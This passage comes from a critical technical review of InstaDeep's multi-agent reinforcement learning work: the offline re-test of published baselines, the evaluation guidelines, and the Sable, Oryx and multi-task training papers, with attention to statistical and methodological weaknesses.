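The published margins were also often small. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced OMIGA in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Global-to-Local Value Regularization*. OMIGA turns a penalty on the whole team for straying from the data into separate penalties for each agent, and they reported that it outperformed the best existing methods "in almost all tasks". The InstaDeep group applied a significance test to the published table and found OMIGA clearly ahead of every rival on only 3 of 24 datasets. With five runs each, such a test will miss many real differences, but the table alone does not establish the claim.

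### The re-test on 47 datasets

The group then trained simple algorithms on the original datasets. For SMAC, it used independent learners with CQL. For tasks with continuous actions, it used both MADDPG with CQL and IDDPG+BC, which consists of independent learners with an added term that rewards copying the data. It trained each algorithm ten times per dataset and scored the final policies over 32 episodes. It took the competing algorithms' scores from their papers.

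On 35 of the 47 datasets, the best simple algorithm matched or beat the best published result. The tables in the appendix allow a finer count, in which a tie means that the test found no significant difference:

| Source of the datasets | Datasets | Clear wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE, from the OMAR paper | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| HalfCheetah, from the OMAR paper | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| MuJoCo, from the OMIGA paper | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
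| SMAC, from the OMIGA paper | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| SMAC, from the CFCQL paper | 16 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 47 | 19 | 16 | 12 |

Some of the simple algorithm's wins are large. On expert data for the one-legged hopper, IDDPG+BC scored 3,553 and OMIGA scored 860. CFCQL held up best against the simple algorithm, which lost twice as often as it won on CFCQL's own SMAC datasets.

Counting ties as successes for the simple algorithm is defensible, since a new and more complicated algorithm should do better. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that two algorithms are equal, and noisy results make ties more likely. On expert data for the map 6h_vs_8z, the simple algorithm won 60% of its battles and CFCQL won 70%, which counts as a tie because the ten runs varied so much.

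For each dataset, the headline figure also uses the better of the group's own algorithms. This affects only the 15 MuJoCo datasets, since the tables list just one such algorithm for the others, but it matters a lot there. IDDPG+BC fell well short of OMIGA on all four datasets for the simulated ant, and MADDPG with CQL had negative returns on two of the HalfCheetah datasets. Someone with only a recorded dataset would not know which of the two to deploy. The appendix also lists a different setting of MADDPG with CQL as the best for each of the three MuJoCo bodies, although the group writes that it avoided tuning for individual tasks.

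Two of the wins look doubtful. On the HalfCheetah data from the OMAR paper, CFCQL's published scores fall from 118.5 to 80.5 and 59.5 as the data get worse, while the group's scores rise from 120 to 165 and 719. This would happen if the published scores used one fixed scale and the group divided each of its scores by the average return in that dataset. Without those two datasets the count would be 33 of 45, so the overall finding does not depend on them.

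The group could not obtain another 70 SMAC datasets because links had broken or the authors had never released the data. It did not choose which datasets were missing, but it never re-tested MAICQ and MADT on their own data.

Because InstaDeep copied its rivals' published scores, a rival's low score can't be blamed on InstaDeep's programming, and the rivals had every reason to get the best out of their own algorithms. But the comparison mixes the idea behind an algorithm with code quality, network size and training length. OMIGA's penalty, for example, might also improve InstaDeep's simple algorithms if someone added it to the same code. The re-test is therefore good evidence that the published scores were not hard to reach and that the papers had used weak baselines, but it doesn't establish whether the new ideas help.

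### Guidelines and the choice of the final policy

Under the paper's guidelines for offline work, researchers should use two or three simulators, with three or four tasks in each, and both good and mixed data. They should compare against at least three or four existing algorithms, usually including behaviour cloning, and release the code for these as well as for their own. They should do ten training runs and test differences for significance. To combine results across tasks, they should rescale scores relative to those of a random policy and an expert policy. Because these reference points are fixed, this avoids the 2022 protocol's problem with normalisation.

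The main score is the return of the final policy, whereas the 2022 protocol uses the best policy found at any point in training. Finding the best policy requires testing many policies in a simulator, but offline learning is meant for settings where a simulator may not exist. In a warehouse, each test would mean running an unproven team in the real building. The guidelines allow regular tests during training to plot curves, as long as the results do not influence the training.

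Reporting the best policy instead of the final one can greatly change a result. On poor data for an ant controlled by four agents, the best policies of IDDPG+BC and MADDPG with CQL scored 975 and 967, but their final policies scored 839 and −1,464.

When researchers score the final policy, the length of training can change which algorithm ranks higher. The group trained behaviour cloning and QMIX with CQL on medium data for the SMAC map 8m, with ten runs each. QMIX with CQL was ahead after 25,000 updates, but it then got worse, and behaviour cloning was ahead after 50,000. Under the guidelines, researchers give every algorithm the same number of updates, but the ranking here still depends on which number they choose. They would need to fix it before seeing any results, or use the lengths from the group's re-test, which were 100,000 updates for SMAC and 200,000 for MuJoCo.

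## Controlled experiments on new algorithms: Sable, Oryx and multi-task training

InstaDeep's re-test took its rivals' scores from their papers, so it could not show whether differences in scores came from the algorithms or from how well they were coded. In a controlled experiment, researchers train all the algorithms themselves under the same conditions, and can use ablation studies to find out what each component contributes. InstaDeep has published such experiments on its own algorithms, Sable and Oryx.

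### How Sable works

Sable builds on the Multi-Agent Transformer, which uses attention to compare every agent with every other. Ten agents require 100 comparisons, and a thousand agents require a million. The transformer also has no memory of observations from earlier steps.

Mahjoub and colleagues replaced attention with retention, a mechanism that other researchers had developed for language models. Retention carries the past in a memory $h_t$ of fixed size:

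$$h_t = \kappa h_{t-1} + K_t^{\top} V_t.$$

The network computes $K_t$ and $V_t$ from what the agents observe at step $t$, and $\kappa$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast old information fades. $h_t$ is a matrix, but the update can be illustrated with single numbers. If three steps add 1, 2 and 3 to the memory and $\kappa = 0.5$, the memory is first 1, then $0.5 \times 1 + 2 = 2.5$, then $0.5 \times 2.5 + 3 = 4.25$. Sable resets the memory to zero when an episode ends, so that information from one episode doesn't carry over into the next. If an episode ended after the second step in this example, the memory after the third step would be 3.

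Adding the three inputs with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 also gives 4.25. Sable can therefore process long stretches of experience in parallel during training and work step by step once deployed.

At each step, an encoder combines all the observations with the memory. A decoder then goes down the list of robots and chooses each one's action in turn. The memory fades once per time step rather than once per robot, so that a robot's observation does not count for less because it came early in the list. Sable also shuffles the robots during training so that it does not learn to depend on one order. *Bridging MARL to SARL* (2026) proposes a multi-agent transformer that does not depend on the order at all.

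For very large teams, Sable splits the agents into chunks, makes comparisons only within each chunk, and passes the fixed-size memory on to the next one. With 32 agents per chunk, a team of 1,024 needs 32 chunks with 1,024 comparisons each, or 32,768 in total, while attention needs over a million. Doubling the team doubles the number of chunks, so memory use grows linearly. However, the encoder can't pass information from later chunks back to earlier ones. In this mode Sable also trains on single time steps, as the Multi-Agent Transformer does, so it seems to lose much of its memory of the past. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) replaced attention with another mechanism, Mamba, and matched the Multi-Agent Transformer's performance, also with linear scaling.

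### Sable on 45 tasks

Mahjoub and colleagues compared Sable with six other algorithms on 45 tasks from six environments, though not all of the others ran in every environment. For each task, they tuned each algorithm over 40 trials, then trained it ten times, for 20 million steps. Sable was best on 34 tasks and the Multi-Agent Transformer on three.

The table gives interquartile means from the preprint, rescaled to between 0 and 1. MASAC is a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that does well at controlling simulated bodies.

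| Environment | Sable | Multi-Agent Transformer | MAPPO | IPPO | MASAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.15 | – |
| MABrax | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| SMAX | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.93 | – |
| Connector | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | – |
| LBF | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | – |
| MPE | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Sable leads by a wide margin in the warehouse and in MPE. In SMAX its interval overlaps with those of the Multi-Agent Transformer and IPPO, and in LBF nearly all the algorithms reach the maximum score. On MABrax, Sable does clearly worse than MASAC. Mahjoub and colleagues attribute this to Sable's training objective, which comes from PPO and usually does worse than soft actor-critic on such tasks.

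Unlike MAPPO, IPPO and MASAC, Sable needs every agent's observations at deployment. This seems to matter little in SMAX and Connector, where IPPO scores 0.93 with each agent using only its own observations. In the warehouse, IPPO scores 0.15, and Sable's advantage could come from pooling observations, from its memory or from choosing the agents' actions in sequence. The Multi-Agent Transformer also pools observations and chooses actions in sequence, so something else must explain why it scores 0.69 and Sable scores 0.81.

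### Memory over time, not retention

Mahjoub and colleagues ran an ablation study on two warehouse tasks and two SMAX tasks. Sable differs from the Multi-Agent Transformer in its retention, its memory and two small details of network design. They added the two design details to the transformer, first separately and then together, and also trained a version of Sable that received only the current time step.

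In the warehouse, the details helped the transformer slightly, but full Sable still performed much better. Sable without memory did about as well as the original transformer and worse than the improved one. In SMAX, all versions ended up near the maximum, so those tasks could not show which was better. Mahjoub and colleagues conclude that Sable's advantage comes from its memory over time and not from retention itself.

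The conclusion fits the data, although the evidence comes from only two warehouse tasks with four robots each. The study also did not test a Multi-Agent Transformer with memory. If such a network matched Sable, retention's contribution would be to provide memory using fewer computing resources, which is still useful. In another warehouse test, Sable performed equally well and used less computer memory when it processed its experience in pieces up to 16 times shorter.

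### A thousand agents

The group built a simulator called Neom because none of the usual ones suited a test with a thousand agents. The agents must arrange themselves into a repeating pattern, and their shared reward depends on how far the team's pattern is from the target. With 1,024 agents, the Multi-Agent Transformer needed more memory than the graphics card's 80 gigabytes. Independent learners fitted easily, but their performance worsened during training. Sable kept a stable return, which Mahjoub and colleagues take to mean that 40–50% of the agents reached their target.

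The test is good evidence about computer memory use but weaker evidence of coordination, because each agent in Neom observes whether its own position is correct. The main difficulty for an agent is probably working out its own contribution to a reward that depends on a thousand other agents, rather than avoiding collisions or dividing up work. Sable's lead over the transformer was also small wherever both could run.

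### How Oryx learns from recorded data

*Oryx* (Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2025) adapts Sable's network to offline learning and combines it with implicit constraint Q-learning (ICQ), the method behind the older algorithm MAICQ. ICQ avoids extrapolation error by estimating values only from recorded actions, so inflated values for unrecorded actions cannot enter the training target.

The policy then learns by weighted copying. Each recorded action gets a weight proportional to

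$$\exp\left(\frac{A}{\alpha}\right),$$

where the advantage $A$ measures how much better the action is than the policy's average choice. Take two recorded actions with advantages of 1 and −1. With $\alpha = 1$, the better one gets 88% of the weight. With $\alpha = 10$, it gets only 55%, and the method comes close to plain behaviour cloning.

Oryx applies this to one agent at a time, in random order, and takes into account the recorded actions of the agents before it. This works because the advantage of a joint action is the sum of the agents' advantages, each measured given the earlier agents' actions:

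$$A(\tau, a) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} A^{i_j}\left(\tau, a^{i_1}, \dots, a^{i_{j-1}}, a^{i_j}\right).$$

In the earlier example of two robots at either end of a narrow aisle, the team earns 1 if one goes and the other waits, and 0 otherwise. If both flip coins, they earn 0.5 on average. In a record where the first robot goes and the second waits, going has an advantage of 0, because the second robot might still do either. But given that the first robot goes, waiting earns 1 instead of the average 0.5, an advantage of 0.5. With Oryx, the second robot can therefore learn to wait when the first goes. Robots that learned separately from a log containing both good plans would find going and waiting equally good, and would keep flipping coins.

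### The T-maze and Connector

Formanek and colleagues built a small maze to test each part of Oryx. Two agents must first pick different colours. They then see which end of the maze has which colour, but they see their own choice only once, so they have to remember it. They must also get past each other at the junction. The team earns a reward of 1 if each agent reaches the end with its colour. One dataset mixes successes and failures from throughout a training run, while the expert dataset contains only successes.

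| Version | Mixed data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|
| Full Oryx | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Without memory | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Without earlier agents' actions | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Without ICQ | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The scores without memory are a little above one half, roughly what two agents would get if they reliably went to different ends but had to guess which end was whose.

The group designed the maze to require all these abilities, so the experiment shows that the components work but not that ordinary tasks need them. It also lacks an important comparison with simple behaviour cloning using the same network, which might do well on the expert data because every recorded episode succeeded. The version without ICQ is not a substitute for this comparison, since it relies on plain Q-learning and no longer copies recorded actions.

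A larger test used Connector, a path-laying environment. With few agents, Oryx was only modestly better than the older ICQ method. From 23 agents upwards, Oryx came close to the performance of the online system that had produced the data, while the older method reached about a quarter of that level at 23 agents. The older method is called MAICQ in the main text, but the group used its independent variant, I-ICQ, for the larger teams, for reasons given in the appendix.

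InstaDeep's announcement, *Oryx* (2025), describes the algorithm's performance with 50 agents as stable. Formanek and colleagues used ten training runs for smaller teams but only three for 40 and 50 agents, because of the computation required. The data may also have given Oryx an advantage, because it came from Sable, which chooses actions one agent at a time. Oryx can imitate this directly, whereas agents that act separately cannot.

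### The 65 datasets

In their broadest test, Formanek and colleagues trained Oryx on 65 published datasets and compared its results with the best scores they found in the literature. Oryx matched or beat those scores on 34 of 43 SMAC datasets, 14 of 16 MuJoCo datasets and all six warehouse datasets, or 54 of 65 in total. They report this as "more than 80%" in the published abstract.

As in the group's earlier re-test, a tie counts as a success. According to the appendix, Oryx was clearly ahead on 13 of the SMAC datasets, tied on 21 and behind on nine. On two of the ties, Oryx and most of its rivals won no battles. Some of the clear wins are very large. On good data for the map corridor, Oryx won 97% of its battles and the best rival won 49%. In the smallest warehouse with two robots, Oryx scored 13.2 against 11.2.

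A tie is harder to defend as a success here than in the re-test, because the new and complicated algorithm is now the group's own.

The comparison also omits the simple algorithms from the group's own re-test. On expert data for the one-legged hopper, the best rival in the Oryx tables is ComaDICE, which scored 2,828. The group's IDDPG+BC had scored 3,553 on that dataset a year earlier. The group could have been expected to include it, having just criticised others for weak baselines.

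On SMAC, Formanek and colleagues set $\alpha$ according to the quality of the data: 0.9 for Good datasets, 0.3 for Medium and 0.1 for Poor. This makes sense, since good data are worth copying more closely. But a warehouse operator with one set of logs may have no other controller to compare with the recorded one, and so may not know whether it was good.

### Training on many tasks

Both papers train and test each model on the same task. Hidaoui and colleagues asked whether a model trained on recordings from several tasks can handle new tasks without further training. They used 28 training tasks and 34 test tasks from LBF, RWARE, SMAX and Connector. Many test tasks are much larger than the training tasks. For instance, the training warehouses hold at most eight robots, and the test warehouses hold 16 or 32.

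The researchers trained three models with the same Sable network: Oryx, one with CQL and one with behaviour cloning. To handle teams of different sizes, they filled the places of missing agents with zeros and ignored those places in training. Every batch drew equally on all training tasks. When each batch came from a single task instead, scores on the warehouse test tasks fell by 37%.

Training on multiple tasks instead of one multiplied scores on unseen tasks by 5.4 in the warehouse, 1.3 in LBF, 2.9 in Connector and 3.2 in SMAX. These factors are averages over the three models, but Hidaoui and colleagues describe them as maximum gains, so they show the results at their most favourable. A high factor can also reflect a very low score from single-task training. After training on all eight warehouse tasks, Oryx reached 59% of the return Sable achieved by training online on the test tasks themselves.

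When the group enlarged the warehouse datasets from 122 to 610 recorded rounds of play without adding tasks, scores improved on the training tasks but hardly on new ones. Larger networks improved scores on both, up to about 6 million parameters in the warehouse and fewer in the easier environments.

The version with behaviour cloning supplies the comparison that was missing from the T-maze:

| Model | RWARE | LBF | Connector | SMAX | All test tasks |
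|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oryx | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| CQL | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

Hidaoui and colleagues write that their approach consistently outperforms behaviour cloning, but the table only partly supports this. Behaviour cloning is not the best model in any environment, but in LBF and SMAX the difference between it and the best model is within the margin of error, and the best model varies by environment. Oryx does worse than behaviour cloning in SMAX, and CQL does worse in LBF and Connector. Much of these models' ability on new tasks seems to come from the shared network and the varied data.

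### A bound on the loss in new tasks

Hidaoui and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a trained policy can lose on a new task compared with the best possible policy there:

$$\text{loss} \leq \varepsilon_{\text{train}} + 2L \cdot \min_i d(z_i, z_{\text{test}}).$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the largest loss on any training task, and $d$ measures how different two tasks are. The proof assumes smoothness, meaning that moving any policy from one task to another changes its return by at most $L$ times the distance $d$ between the tasks.

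Suppose the trained team is at most one delivery short of the best policy on the nearest training warehouse, and moving between that warehouse and the new one changes any policy's return by at most two deliveries. The best policy for the new warehouse loses at most two deliveries when moved to the training warehouse, where it is at most one delivery better than the trained team. The trained team loses at most another two when moved to the new warehouse. It is therefore at most $2 + 1 + 2 = 5$ deliveries short of the best policy there.

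The bound fits the experiments. More varied training tasks are likely to include one close to the test task, and a larger network can reduce the training error. But Hidaoui and colleagues concede that smoothness can fail when tasks differ abruptly. It may well fail in their warehouse, where a collision ends the episode, so a few extra robots in a narrow aisle could make a good policy useless.

Even where smoothness holds, the bound can be too loose to predict anything. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, no return can exceed 100. But under the conditions in the appendix, the bound allows a loss of 198 when the transition probabilities differ by one percentage point. The group also could not compute the distance $d$ for its tasks, so it used simple features such as the numbers of robots and shelves instead.

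### The papers against the group's own rules

| | Sable | Oryx | Multi-task study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 10 | 10, but 3 with 40 or 50 agents in Connector | 3 |
| Policy scored | Best, tested again | Final | Best, tested again |
| Summary of results | IQM with 95% bootstrap intervals | Mean, standard deviation and t-test | Mean and standard deviation |
| Rivals' scores | Group trained and tuned all rivals | Copied from papers for the 65 datasets | Group trained all models |

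The Sable paper follows the 2022 protocol closely. Its main departure was to train off-policy algorithms such as MASAC for the full 20 million steps, ten times the protocol's limit, which favoured Sable's competitors. The Oryx paper mostly follows the group's offline guidelines, including the rule to score the final policy, but the choice of $\alpha$ and the missing baselines weaken its comparison.

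The multi-task study is the least strict of the three. Its three runs are probably enough to establish a fivefold gain, but not to rank models whose scores differ by a few hundredths. Hidaoui and colleagues also tested each model 600 times during training and scored the best version, although the group's guidelines for offline learning call for scoring the final one. They do not specify in the main text or the appendix which tasks they used to choose the best version. If they used the training tasks, a user would need a simulator of those tasks to do the same. If they used the test tasks, they chose the model using tasks that were supposed to be new to it, and the reported scores are somewhat too high.
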